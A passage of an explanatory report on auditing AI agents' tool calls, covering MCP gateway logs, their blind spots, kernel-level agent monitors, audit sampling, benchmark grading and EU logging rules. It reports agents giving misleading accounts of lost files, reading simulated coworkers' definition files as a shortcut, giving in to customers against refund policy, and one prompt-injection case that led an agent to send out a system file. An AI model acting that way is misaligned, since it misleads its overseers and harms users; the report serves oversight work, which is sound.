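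Another Cursor bug made commands run in the wrong folder. *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces* describes how reiz_fizz had 20 code repositories open in one window. The agent could specify a folder for each command, but the tool ignored the setting and used the first repository, so new files ended up in the wrong project. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and added that the response had a misleading footer, which left the agent with no way to detect the mistake. reiz_fizz suggested including `pwd`, which prints the current folder, in every call as a check.

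The log of such a call would contain the right command, the right folder and a successful response. Only the assumption that the tool used the folder it received would be wrong.

### The files that Gemini CLI lost

A confusion about folders may also explain a well-known incident from July 2025, which many people cite as a case of an AI agent destroying a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Slashdot reports that Gupta asked it to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder. The agent ran two Windows commands:

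```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The first command should create a folder one level above the current one (`..` means "one level up"), and the second should move the files into it. But neither Gupta nor the agent could find the new folder on the desktop. The agent then told Gupta that it had lost the data, and suggested that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently".

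Gupta published an account that developed this explanation. Because the folder did not exist, Windows had supposedly renamed each file to `anuraag_xyz project`, overwriting the previous one. Gupta disclosed that an AI had helped write the analysis and asked experts to correct it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats the overwriting explanation and describes the files as permanently deleted. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* also treats the data as destroyed.

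Programmers on the forum Hacker News soon found problems with that account, in a discussion that frontpage has copied. Two of them pointed out that Windows doesn't overwrite files in this way. If the destination folder doesn't exist, `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." The output contained no error from `mkdir` either. After the `move` command, the agent had listed the original folder and found only subfolders, which suggests that the files had gone somewhere. If they had overwritten one another, the last one should still have existed under the new name, but it did not appear in the listings.

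The last comment in the thread quotes a GitHub follow-up in which Gupta said the files had turned up in the root of the C: drive and apologised for raising the alarm. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the command output much better than the explanation that the files were overwritten.

Nobody in the discussion established how the files got there. Before the follow-up, one commenter had guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that `..` pointed to an unexpected place because the tool ran its commands from another folder. If so, both commands succeeded and the responses were accurate. The agent first inferred that the files were next to the project folder, and later that they no longer existed. The log supported neither conclusion, because the destination was relative to a starting folder that the command did not specify.

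The agent had also told Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so it had no basis for saying that the files were gone. Searching the whole drive would have corrected the story before it reached the press.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, describes the general problem using a program that copies a file from one computer to another over a network. The file can be damaged when the first computer reads it from disk, while it crosses the network, or when the second computer writes it. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the damage in transit, so the program would still have to read the finished copy back from the second disk and compare it with the original.

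"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" concludes that some functions can be completely correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection, because only those applications define what counts as success. In one example, each link in a group of connected networks checked data for transmission errors, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one of the computers joining the networks occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, which the link checks didn't cover. The swaps damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts.

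They made the same point about acknowledgements. A network can confirm that it delivered a message to a computer, but the sender usually wants to know whether the program there acted on it, which only that program can confirm. An MCP gateway has much the same limitation. It can confirm that the refund request reached the server and that a response came back, but the payment company has to confirm the refund and the bank has to confirm the payment.

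The argument applies less well to refunds in other ways. The file-copying program can check its work by comparing the copy's bytes with the original's. The shop has no original to compare a refund with, so somebody has to write down what the correct result would be. A failed file copy is also easy to repeat, while repeating a refund can cost another $40. And the shop can't inspect the customer's bank account, so it may have to rely on the payment company's report of the final step.

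Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave the job of checking to the application at the endpoint. With an agent, the shop would do better to give the comparison to ordinary code in the harness or to a separate program than to the model that requested the refund, because the model's report is what the shop wants to check.

A gateway log is still useful, even though a record from the middle of the path can't prove what happened at the end. The 1984 paper says that partial checks inside a network can be worthwhile, mainly because they catch common errors early and save the ends from repeating work. Similarly, a log that shows a rejected refund saves an investigator from looking for a payment that the tool refused to make.

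### Tools that return the saved record

A developer can narrow the gap by designing the tool's response as evidence. Suppose the shop's order tool makes its change in a single database transaction, waits for the commit, and then returns the record before and after:

```json
{
  "order": "1042",
  "before": { "version": 7, "status": "paid" },
  "after":  { "version": 8, "status": "refunded" }
}
```

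The log would now contain S and S′ for this record, so a reader would not have to infer them from "ok". The reader could see that the call changed the status and that the order had not already been "refunded". If the tool also rejects writes based on an old version, the reader can rule out an overwritten edit. PostgreSQL 18 and later can return the old and new values from the same update, so the tool doesn't need a separate read that might include somebody else's change.

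The developer still has to make the tool wait for the transaction to commit before it responds. PostgreSQL returns those values before the commit, and a later step in the same transaction can fail and undo the update, so a tool that responded too early could report a change that never took effect. The returned values may also leave out changes that triggers made in other tables, such as an update to the stock count.

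For a change to the shop's own database, such a response comes close to what Mansoor and colleagues mean by an atomic tool, but falls short because the connection can still break after the commit. They recommend that tools also provide operation identifiers and a way to look up an operation's status, so that an agent that receives no response can find out what happened.

The design helps much less when someone else's system makes the change. The shop's tool can return the payment company's refund record exactly as the company saved it, but on the day of the call that record's status is "pending".

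## Which agent actions does the log miss or record too coarsely?

A gateway log misses any action that doesn't go through the gateway. Other actions do go through it but leave an entry too vague to show what they might have changed. Sending the missed calls through a gateway fixes the missing entries, but the vague ones require a more specific tool or a second record.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

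The shop's refund and email tools run on remote servers, but a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can also run on the agent's own computer. In this arrangement, called stdio, the harness starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The messages have the same format as those sent to a remote server, but they never cross a network, so a gateway on the network can't record them.

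A gateway can log calls to local MCP servers if it runs on the same computer as the agent, so AuthZed's warning that gateways miss these calls entirely is too broad. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a preview of such a proxy for Windows, described as logging every interaction between agents and the MCP servers, local or remote, in a Windows registry. That description doesn't cover servers outside the registry.

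A harness's built-in tools don't use MCP messages. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code's built-in tools as its foundation and MCP as one of several extensions. When Claude Code edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness makes the edit itself, so the gateway records nothing.

A gateway that sees only MCP calls misses almost all of a coding agent's tool calls. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,996,558 tool calls from coding-agent sessions. Only 1.4% went to MCP tools, so a gateway in front of every MCP server would have recorded at most that share. More than 45% were shell commands, 14.7% read files and 14.0% edited them. The researchers could count these calls because the agents' harnesses had recorded them. The developers had all opted into publishing their sessions, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the 1.4% figure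 doesn't carry over to a support agent with two remote tools.

The sessions also contained slightly more shell commands that contact other computers, such as `curl` and `ssh`, than MCP calls. If the shop's agent requested a refund this way, the refund would appear in the payment company's records but not in the gateway log. An agent or its developer may prefer this route for practical reasons. Willison (2025) wrote in the blog entry *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents because he found command-line programs and software libraries more effective.

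Agents with a shell may also approach tasks in ways nobody planned for. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested agents on simulated office work, including tasks where the agent had to get information from coworkers by chat. While the researchers were developing the test, some agents read the files that defined the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. A log of chat calls would not have shown where those agents got their information. The researchers encrypted the files before the runs they reported.

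### Four log entries for a refund

Even if every action passes through the gateway, the entries can differ greatly in value. Here are four that the shop's agent might leave while refunding order 1042:

```
create_refund   order 1042, $40                re_881, pending
run_command     python refunds.py today.csv    exit code 0, "done"
run_code        12 lines of Python             "Refunded 3 orders"
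click           x=612, y=388                   ok
```

| Entry | What a reader could infer | What else the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Typed refund call | The agent requested one $40 refund on order 1042 | The payment company's record of re_881 |
| Shell command | The agent asked for a script to run on a file | The script and the file as they were at the time |
| Code block | The code reported three refunds | The code and a record of each call it made |
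| Browser click | The agent clicked a point on the screen | A picture of the screen just before the click |

A typed tool accepts only certain named arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The log entry for a call therefore shows the kind of change, the order and the amount, and the response contains an identifier to look up. The call may have had other effects, but a reader at least knows where to start checking.

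A log entry showing that `refunds.py` ran doesn't show whether it refunded one customer, a hundred or none. If the agent wrote the script through a logged call, the log may contain its text. Otherwise somebody has to find the version that ran and that day's `today.csv`. The exit code is weak evidence, because Bash normally returns only the last command's code when one shell call runs several commands in sequence. If the refund script failed and `echo done` then succeeded, the call would return a success code.

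Agents often run several commands in one call. Mak and colleagues tested agents that had only a shell on two sets of tasks. In the set based in a software company, the agents ran a median of four commands per call. In the set covering banking, consulting and law, the median was 1.5 commands, but the typical call contained 12 lines of code. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) therefore recommends examining the commands an agent runs, not just the number of Bash calls.

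*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results, split shell calls at operators such as `&&` and classified each part by its first word. This shows which commands the agent wrote, but not which ones ran or how many times. A command after `&&` runs only if the one before it succeeded, and a command inside a loop may run many times.

Bundling can also hide repetition. On the software-company tasks, 16.2% of calls by agents with only typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for agents with only a shell. Mak and colleagues suggest this may be because a shell call can combine repeated operations. Searching the log for two identical entries would miss a double refund if one script issued both refunds.

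A shell tool may not record even its effects on local files. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one such tool, which warns the model that the tool does not track which files a command touched and suggests running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. Those commands can reveal changes to a project's files, but not effects elsewhere, such as a refund.

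Putting tools on remote servers doesn't solve this problem, because a remote tool can itself be a shell. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools for running shell commands across 640 internet-facing MCP servers. Even if a gateway recorded every call to such a tool, a reader of the log might not be able to tell what the commands did.

A click logged only as coordinates is the hardest entry to interpret. A screenshot might show a "Refund" button at those coordinates, but the page could have changed between the screenshot and the click. The refund amount would be in an earlier entry, perhaps `type "40"`, which doesn't identify the field. A browser tool that records the element, as in `click button "Refund $40"`, would make the log much easier to read, but the entry still wouldn't show whether the website accepted the click.

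### Code that calls MCP tools

A gateway log shows the tool calls made inside a code block only if those calls go through the gateway. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed letting agents write programs that use MCP tools, mainly to reduce the text the model has to process. Normally every tool response goes into the model's input, even if the agent only needs to copy it to another tool. In Anthropic's example, the new design cuts the text from 150,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) to 2,000.

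Each MCP tool becomes a small function in a file. The agent reads the files it needs and writes a program that calls the functions. For the shop, the program might include:

```
orders = get_orders(status="returned")
small = [o for o in orders if o.amount <= 50]
for o in small:
    create_refund(o.id, o.amount)
print(f"Refunded {len(small)} orders")
```

In Anthropic's sample code, each function passes its arguments to `callMCPTool`, which sends them to the MCP server. The post doesn't discuss logs, but the design implies that a gateway could still record `get_orders` and every `create_refund` call on the way to the server. The filter, the loop, the printed message and any file the program saved locally would stay in the environment that runs the code.

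If three of 200 returned orders cost $50 or less, the gateway log would contain one lookup and three refunds, while the harness might record only one block of code and the text "Refunded 3 orders". The gateway log is more detailed here and can expose a wrong summary, because the printed number is the length of the list, not a count of successful refunds. If one refund failed without stopping the program, the agent would still read "3", but the gateway log would contain the failure. One of Anthropic's samples, which copies contacts into a sales database, counts its updates in the same way.

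The log can contain more than the model read, as it can when the gateway filters a response. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and prints the number of pending orders and the first five, and the model reads only that output. The MCP client can also replace email addresses with placeholders before the model reads them and restore the real ones in the next tool call, so the gateway would record addresses that the model never saw.

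If the program skipped order 1042, the gateway log would contain neither a refund call for it nor the reason it was skipped. An investigator would need the code to find out whether the order cost more than $50 or the agent had written the filter incorrectly.

This assumes that the program has no other way to reach the outside world. Mak and colleagues tested a restricted version, programmatic tool calling, in which the agent's program can call typed tools but has no shell or other means of acting. Their agents made about two typed calls per program, so few steps were usually hidden.

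### Pairing model traffic with system events

When an agent runs a script from a shell, the call log leaves out the programs the operating system starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines such events with the agent's messages to and from its model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever chosen events occur.

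Some of AgentSight's probes attach to the encryption library, where they read the agent's messages before encryption and the model's replies after decryption. Others report when the agent or any program descended from it starts another program, opens a file or connects to an address. AgentSight then links a model reply to later events using three clues:

- The program that acted descends from the agent's own process.
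- The event happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

For `python refunds.py today.csv`, AgentSight could show more than the call log does, including that the script opened the order file and connected to the payment company, but not how much money the script refunded.

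Zheng and colleagues describe three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack. In another, an agent kept repeating a failed search, and in the third, six coding agents delayed one another by locking shared files. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues "definitively" establish cause, but they did not measure how often the links are wrong. Two agents working at the same time could easily produce similar events within half a second.

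### Labels that stay with files

Suppose the shop asks its agent to email a group of customers the next morning. The agent writes a script and schedules it. In the morning, the system's scheduler starts the script, perhaps long after the agent has exited. The script's process doesn't descend from the agent and starts hours outside AgentSight's time window, so AgentSight would probably not connect the emails to the agent.

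Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching labels to what the agent touches. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the part of the program that sent it a numbered label.
2. Any program it starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled program writes a file, the kernel probes associate the label with that file.
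4. A program that later opens or runs the file takes on the label. Network connections can carry it too.

The emailing script would still have its label the next morning, so an investigator could trace the emails to the exchange in which the agent wrote the script. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows files from one program to another, and in a controlled test it recovered a chain that the application's own trace had missed.

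Bao and colleagues staged one attack through a scheduled program and another through an instruction left in a file for a later session. In both cases the labels led back to the original exchange. They argue that AgentSight's design would have missed both links, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

They did compare how much the two systems slow an agent down. The table gives the added running time in both studies, which used similar but not identical tasks:

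| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These are averages of three runs in the first study and five in the second, and a model's response time varies from run to run, so small differences mean little. For example, AgentLoupe with its labelling switched off appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster. The slowdown looks acceptable for most office or coding work.

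The accuracy of the labels is less certain, because Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe misses a link or adds a false one. Since a label shows contact rather than use, a backup program that opened the emailing script could take on the script's label despite having nothing to do with the emails. To limit this spread, AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt and lets users exclude known sources of noise.

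### Linking a logged command to a process

Without such labels, an investigator has to work out which process belongs to which logged command. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that a wrong match can be worse than leaving a command unmatched, because it may blame one agent for what another did. ExecWeave can link a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits within a time window, which is at most three seconds by default.

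Even this cautious rule can link a command to the wrong process if ExecWeave misses the real one but observes a similar one, as Wong and Chen's tests confirmed. ExecWeave's portable version takes periodic snapshots, so it can miss a program that starts and finishes between two of them. The snapshots also added between 62.3% and 408.8% to the running time of three test workloads. Those workloads consisted of file operations and short programs, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less.

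Like AgentSight, the other systems watch only the computer on which the agent's programs run, not the payment company's servers.

### Where a gateway can cover nearly everything

The shop could avoid most of these gaps. Its support agent needs a refund tool, an email tool and perhaps an order lookup, all typed and remote, so the harness can leave out shell, browser and file tools. Network rules can limit the agent's computer to the model provider and the gateway, and the payment key can stay on the refund server, which accepts calls only from the gateway. The agent can then issue refunds only through the gateway. As long as the gateway writes its log reliably, a missing refund entry is strong evidence that the agent made no refund call, and operating-system monitoring would add little.

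Somebody still has to check that the system matches this description, and recheck it when the system changes. For example, a developer who adds a general code tool for one report may also give the agent a new route to the network.

Restricting an agent to typed tools can make it less capable. In Mak and colleagues' tests, agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only typed tools on the software-company tasks, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the professional tasks. Programmatic tool calling also trailed the shell, by an average of 21.2 points on the software-company tasks and 7.7 on the professional tasks. The researchers built the 60 typed tools for the software-company tasks themselves, and the tools didn't cover everything a shell could reach, so a better set might have narrowed the difference. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the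 company can isolate the code that agents run, and programmatic tool calling where its rules require a fixed set of approved tools.

An agent at a refund desk would probably lose little without a shell, because the job needs only a few actions and the shop can name them in advance. A coding agent would lose much of its usefulness. A company that runs a coding agent will get a fuller record from the harness, plus operating-system events for the scripts, than from a gateway that handles one call in seventy.

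## When is the log enough, and when must the system be checked?

The log is enough to establish what an agent tried to do and what it read, but someone has to check the system to establish what changed. Checking is most worthwhile when a wrong change would be harmful and the tool's response is weak evidence of what changed.

### Questions the log answers alone

Suppose the customer who placed order 1042 demands $400 for a $40 item, and the agent gives in. The gateway has a rule against refunds over $100:

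```
14:20:07  create_refund  order 1042, $400    denied: over $100
14:20:31  create_refund  order 1042, $40     re_881, pending
```

The payment company has a record of one $40 refund, and it would have the same record if the agent had refused the customer from the start. Only the log shows that the agent tried to pay out ten times the price, which the shop would want to know before raising the limit.

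The log is better evidence than the system state of what an agent attempted, because a blocked or failed attempt may change nothing. Reading data may leave no trace in the system either. If the agent opens another customer's order and repeats the address in a chat, the order stays the same. If the agent deletes a note and then restores it, the final state won't show that the note was ever missing.

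The log also shows what information the agent was using. Suppose the order lookup returned a price of $40, the agent refunded $40, and a colleague later corrected the price to $35. Someone who checked only the order would think the agent had refunded too much. The logged response shows that the refund matched the price the agent had read, as long as nothing altered the response on its way to the agent.

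A log with complete arguments and responses can therefore establish whether the agent called a tool, what arguments it used, what the tools had returned before its next step, and whether it attempted a forbidden call, unless a person denied that call before it reached the gateway. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, usually through a confirmation prompt in the application. If a supervisor denies the $400 refund at that prompt, the harness never sends the request and the gateway has nothing to record, so the shop would need the harness's own record of the attempt.

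### Calls whose effects need checking

The gap between response and effect matters mainly for writes, which are calls that change data or set something in motion.

The response to a write is more likely to be misleading when the tool is opaque, like a script whose text the log doesn't contain, or when a third party runs the tool and may change it without notice. The same is true when the work can finish after the response, or when other people or programs write to the same data, so that one change can overwrite another.

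A mistake is also more serious when its effect is hard to reverse or when a retry could repeat the effect. The shop can delete a wrong note but can't unsend an email, and retrying a refund request that timed out may refund the customer twice.

| Call | What matters about it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | Changes nothing | Log |
| Request a $400 refund, which the gateway denies | Never reached the tool | Log |
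| Add a note to the order | The shop's own tool returns the saved note, and staff can easily correct it | Log, with an occasional check |
| Change the stock count | Staff and other programs change the same number | Database, soon after the call |
| Refund $40 | Moves money through a third party, finishes days later, and a retry may pay twice | Payment company, before any retry and again after the bank has had time to act |
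| Email the customer | Can't be recalled, and delivery happens later | Mail company's delivery record |
| Run a script that edits many orders | The log doesn't show what the script did | The orders it was supposed to change, and some that it wasn't |

Whether the log is enough depends on the amount at stake and the question being asked, as well as the type of call. The shop might rely on the log for a $2 refund but check the system for every refund over $100. The logged request may be enough when a manager wants to know whether the agent followed the instruction to refund $40, but it isn't enough when the customer writes to say that the money never came.

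Reads sometimes need a check too, since an incomplete order lookup can lead the agent to refund the wrong amount. A reviewer would look for that mistake in the order database rather than in the payment company's records.

### What a tool's annotations are worth

MCP has labels that seem to answer some of these questions. When an MCP server lists its tools, it can attach annotations that describe how each tool behaves. The July 2026 schema from Model Context Protocol defines four yes-or-no annotations:

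| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

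By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can write data, destroy data, repeat its effect if called again, and reach the outside world. According to a March review by Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

All four annotations are hints because the server writes them and nothing in the protocol tests them. A server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. A label may also be wrong because the developer made a mistake or later added a write to the tool without updating the label. When contributors first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it knew it couldn't trust. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets each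 client decide which servers to trust.

Even truthful annotations don't match the shop's conditions very well. An email tool only adds messages, so its developer could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can take back a sent email. A refund tool that only creates refund records could carry the same label. `idempotentHint` fits better because it concerns the danger of a retry. But none of the four hints covers work that finishes later or data that other people also change.

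Annotations can still help the shop decide which log entries to check. The shop can rely on them for its own servers, where its developers can read the code. For an outside server, a sensible rule is to let annotations add checks but never remove them. The shop checks the effects of any tool the server labels destructive, and doesn't skip a check it would otherwise have made because a tool is labeled read-only.

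To apply such a rule to old calls, the shop needs the annotations from the time of each call. They appear in the reply to `tools/list`, the request for a server's list of tools, not in the `tools/call` entry. The list can change, so a gateway would have to store each version.

If the shop needs to be sure that a tool can't write, it should enforce that outside the tool, for example by giving an order-lookup server a read-only database login. The server's label would then hardly matter, because the database would reject any write.

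Annotations may become more detailed. By March, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, and a working group is considering whether tool responses should carry annotations as well. An annotation on a response could describe one particular call instead of the tool in general, but it would still be the server's own statement about what it had done.

### How many wrong effects a sample finds

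Suppose the shop's agents now make 2,000 writes a day. In 0.5% of them, the effect differs from the logged call or response, and in 80% of those cases no error reveals the difference. These figures are invented, and the shop would have to check some writes to learn its own.

```
2,000 writes × 0.5%                = 10 wrong effects a day
10 wrong effects × 80% silent      = 8 that no error reveals

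Check a random 200 writes (10%):     8 × 10% = 0.8 found
Check the riskiest 200 writes (10%): 8 × 50% = 4 found
```

The last line assumes that half of the silent cases are among the riskiest tenth of writes. If only a tenth of them were in that group, choosing writes by risk would find no more silent cases than choosing at random.

A random sample of 200 writes would contain 0.8 silent cases a day on average, but on about 43% of days it would contain none of the eight (0.9 to the eighth power). One day with no silent cases in the sample is therefore weak evidence that there were none that day. Even with 28 silent cases a day, the sample would miss all of them about one day in twenty.

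Checking by risk finds five times as many silent cases but overstates how common they are. It finds four in 200 writes, a rate of 2%, which would suggest 40 a day across all 2,000 writes instead of the actual eight. It also misses the four cases among the other 1,800 writes, where the rate is about 0.2%. A small random sample of those writes would find few of them, but over time it would show whether the shop had judged risk correctly. If the shop checked 100 of them a day, it would find about seven silent cases in a month. Finding far more would mean that the shop was choosing the wrong calls for its risk-based checks.

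The shop also has to decide what "riskiest" means. The calls most likely to go wrong may not be the most costly errors. Ten wrong $40 refunds cost as much as one wrong $400 refund, so it would be reasonable to rank writes by the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. The shop would then probably find fewer errors but prevent larger losses.

All these figures assume that a check always recognises a wrong effect, but a check made while a refund is still pending may not.

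Sampling makes sense mainly when checks take a lot of work, for instance because a person has to read an email or compare two documents. If a program can look up a refund by its identifier, checking all 2,000 writes takes 2,000 extra reads a day, or about one every 43 seconds. Most services could handle that easily. The shop's staff could then check only the writes that a program can't judge.

### Why tests of agents score the final state

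The designers of an agent test can check every run because they control the whole system. They know what the database contained at the start, nobody else writes to it, and they decided in advance what it should contain at the end.

τ-bench, which Sierra released in June 2024, works this way. Sierra builds customer-service agents, and the test simulates their job. A language model plays the customer, while the agent under test talks to it, follows a policy document and uses tools to look things up in a database and change them. The grader looks at the final state of the database.

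Scoring the final state allows agents to complete a task in different ways. One agent may look up the customer first and another the order, and an extra search does no harm, so requiring one exact series of calls would fail good work. Grading by the closing message would pass agents that only say they have issued a refund. Comparing databases also gives the same result every time, and nobody has to interpret a conversation.

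AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated shopping, payment and other personal apps, also examines the final state. It checks for unwanted changes as well as the requested ones, so an agent that pays the right person but also deletes a contact can fail.

Newer versions of τ-bench keep the approach. Sierra published τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. τ³-bench adds a test of voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks from the text version. Because Sierra uses the same tools, policies and database check for both, the scores of voice and text agents are directly comparable. Another addition, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), covers customer support at a financial company. The agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 linked documents and then make account changes that comply with them.

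Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may ignore a security policy or skip a required confirmation and still produce the right result. If the shop's agent refunded $40 without asking the customer for the confirmation the policy required, the database would look the same as if it had asked. The agent that first tried to refund $400 would also pass a check of the final state.

A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures alike. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents, one that fails because of a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project. Both get the same score, but nobody would want to use the second agent.

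They found a related problem in τ-bench's airline tasks. In 13 of the tasks they analysed, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent to break the company's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old now, so we can't infer much about current agents from the comparison. But it shows that two agents can fail equally often for different reasons, and an airline would care about the difference because real customers will also press agents to break policy.

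The expected state can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did worse. They had language models review the logs of these tasks and then checked each one by hand. Of the 50 airline tasks, 25 had flaws: nine expected actions that conflicted with the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

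Without the flawed tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score, written pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task would score only 33%. Dropping the hardest tasks would have caused part of the rise even if those tasks had been sound, but the review by hand is good evidence that many agents had failed because of flaws in the tasks.

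Princeton's public leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now carries a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and offers a version without them. It also scores agents on consistency, robustness and safety. Sierra has since included fixes from users in τ³-bench.

The shop could make the same kind of mistake. If it checks order 1042 for a $40 refund and finds $35, the agent may have refunded too little, or whoever wrote the check may have forgotten a $5 discount. The log would help settle this because it would show the price the agent looked up.

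### What EU law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and remote biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that refunds online orders probably would not.

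Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the main rule. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must include events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially since its approval;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

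A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use could be both.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention tool calls, arguments or responses, and it doesn't require a log to show whether an action took effect.

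Suppose a hiring agent emails an applicant an interview invitation. The log records the email as "queued", but the email bounces and the applicant never hears from the company. The log might have to cover the bounce as an event relevant to monitoring the system, but the text doesn't specify this. The European Commission is to issue guidelines on applying these requirements, and they may clarify the point.

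The deployer's other duties may matter more here. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. A company that sees only "queued" in its logs may never find out that applicants aren't receiving their invitations. The duty to monitor could therefore lead a careful company to check the effects of tool calls, even though the rule on logs doesn't explicitly require it.

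Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the matching rule for providers. Six months would cover the 30 days that a bank may take to return a failed refund, whereas two of the gateway products described earlier keep their logs for only 7 and 14 days by default. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company that uses an outside mail service might have to keep its own gateway log but would not be responsible for the mail service's delivery records.

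None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the official text, which took effect on July 27, 2026 and sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment does not change the wording of the three articles on logs, but the Commission may limit the requirements for some Annex I products if the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.

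If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act's logging duties would therefore not apply to a hiring agent that a company introduced in November 2027, unless the agent's design later changed significantly.

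## How can logged calls be matched to actual changes?

Matching a logged call to a change requires evidence that the change happened and a way to tell which call caused it. The weakest useful evidence is a response that contains the saved record, because it comes from the tool itself. A separate read of the system is better. An idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no second effect, can also link the call to the resulting record. The strongest evidence is a change record that neither the agent nor the tool writes, with an identifier that links it to the call.

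### Evidence in the response

If the shop's order tool returns the saved order with its new version number, staff can later compare the logged response with the order itself. Suppose the log shows version 8 for order 1042. If staff look up the order and find version 8, they are seeing the state the call left. If they find version 7, either they read an out-of-date copy or the tool responded before the database had committed the change. If they find version 9, somebody has changed the order since, so a value that differs from the log isn't necessarily the tool's fault.

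Developers also use version numbers to stop an agent from acting on old data, but the number doesn't show whether a change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read that a data snapshot is ready for release. A routine audit update and a failed validation both advance the version, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. In the shop, a colleague's note on order 1042 would advance the version just as a manual refund would, so a strict version check would block the agent's refund either way. A narrower condition, such as "the order has no refund yet", would let the agent proceed after the note.

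A program can also check whether a response is plausible before the agent relies on it. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) derived rules from normal tool responses, such as that a price is always positive or a status is one of a few known words. When a response breaks a rule, their monitor leaves the response unchanged and adds a warning with the broken rule and other tools the agent could try. The agent then decides what to do.

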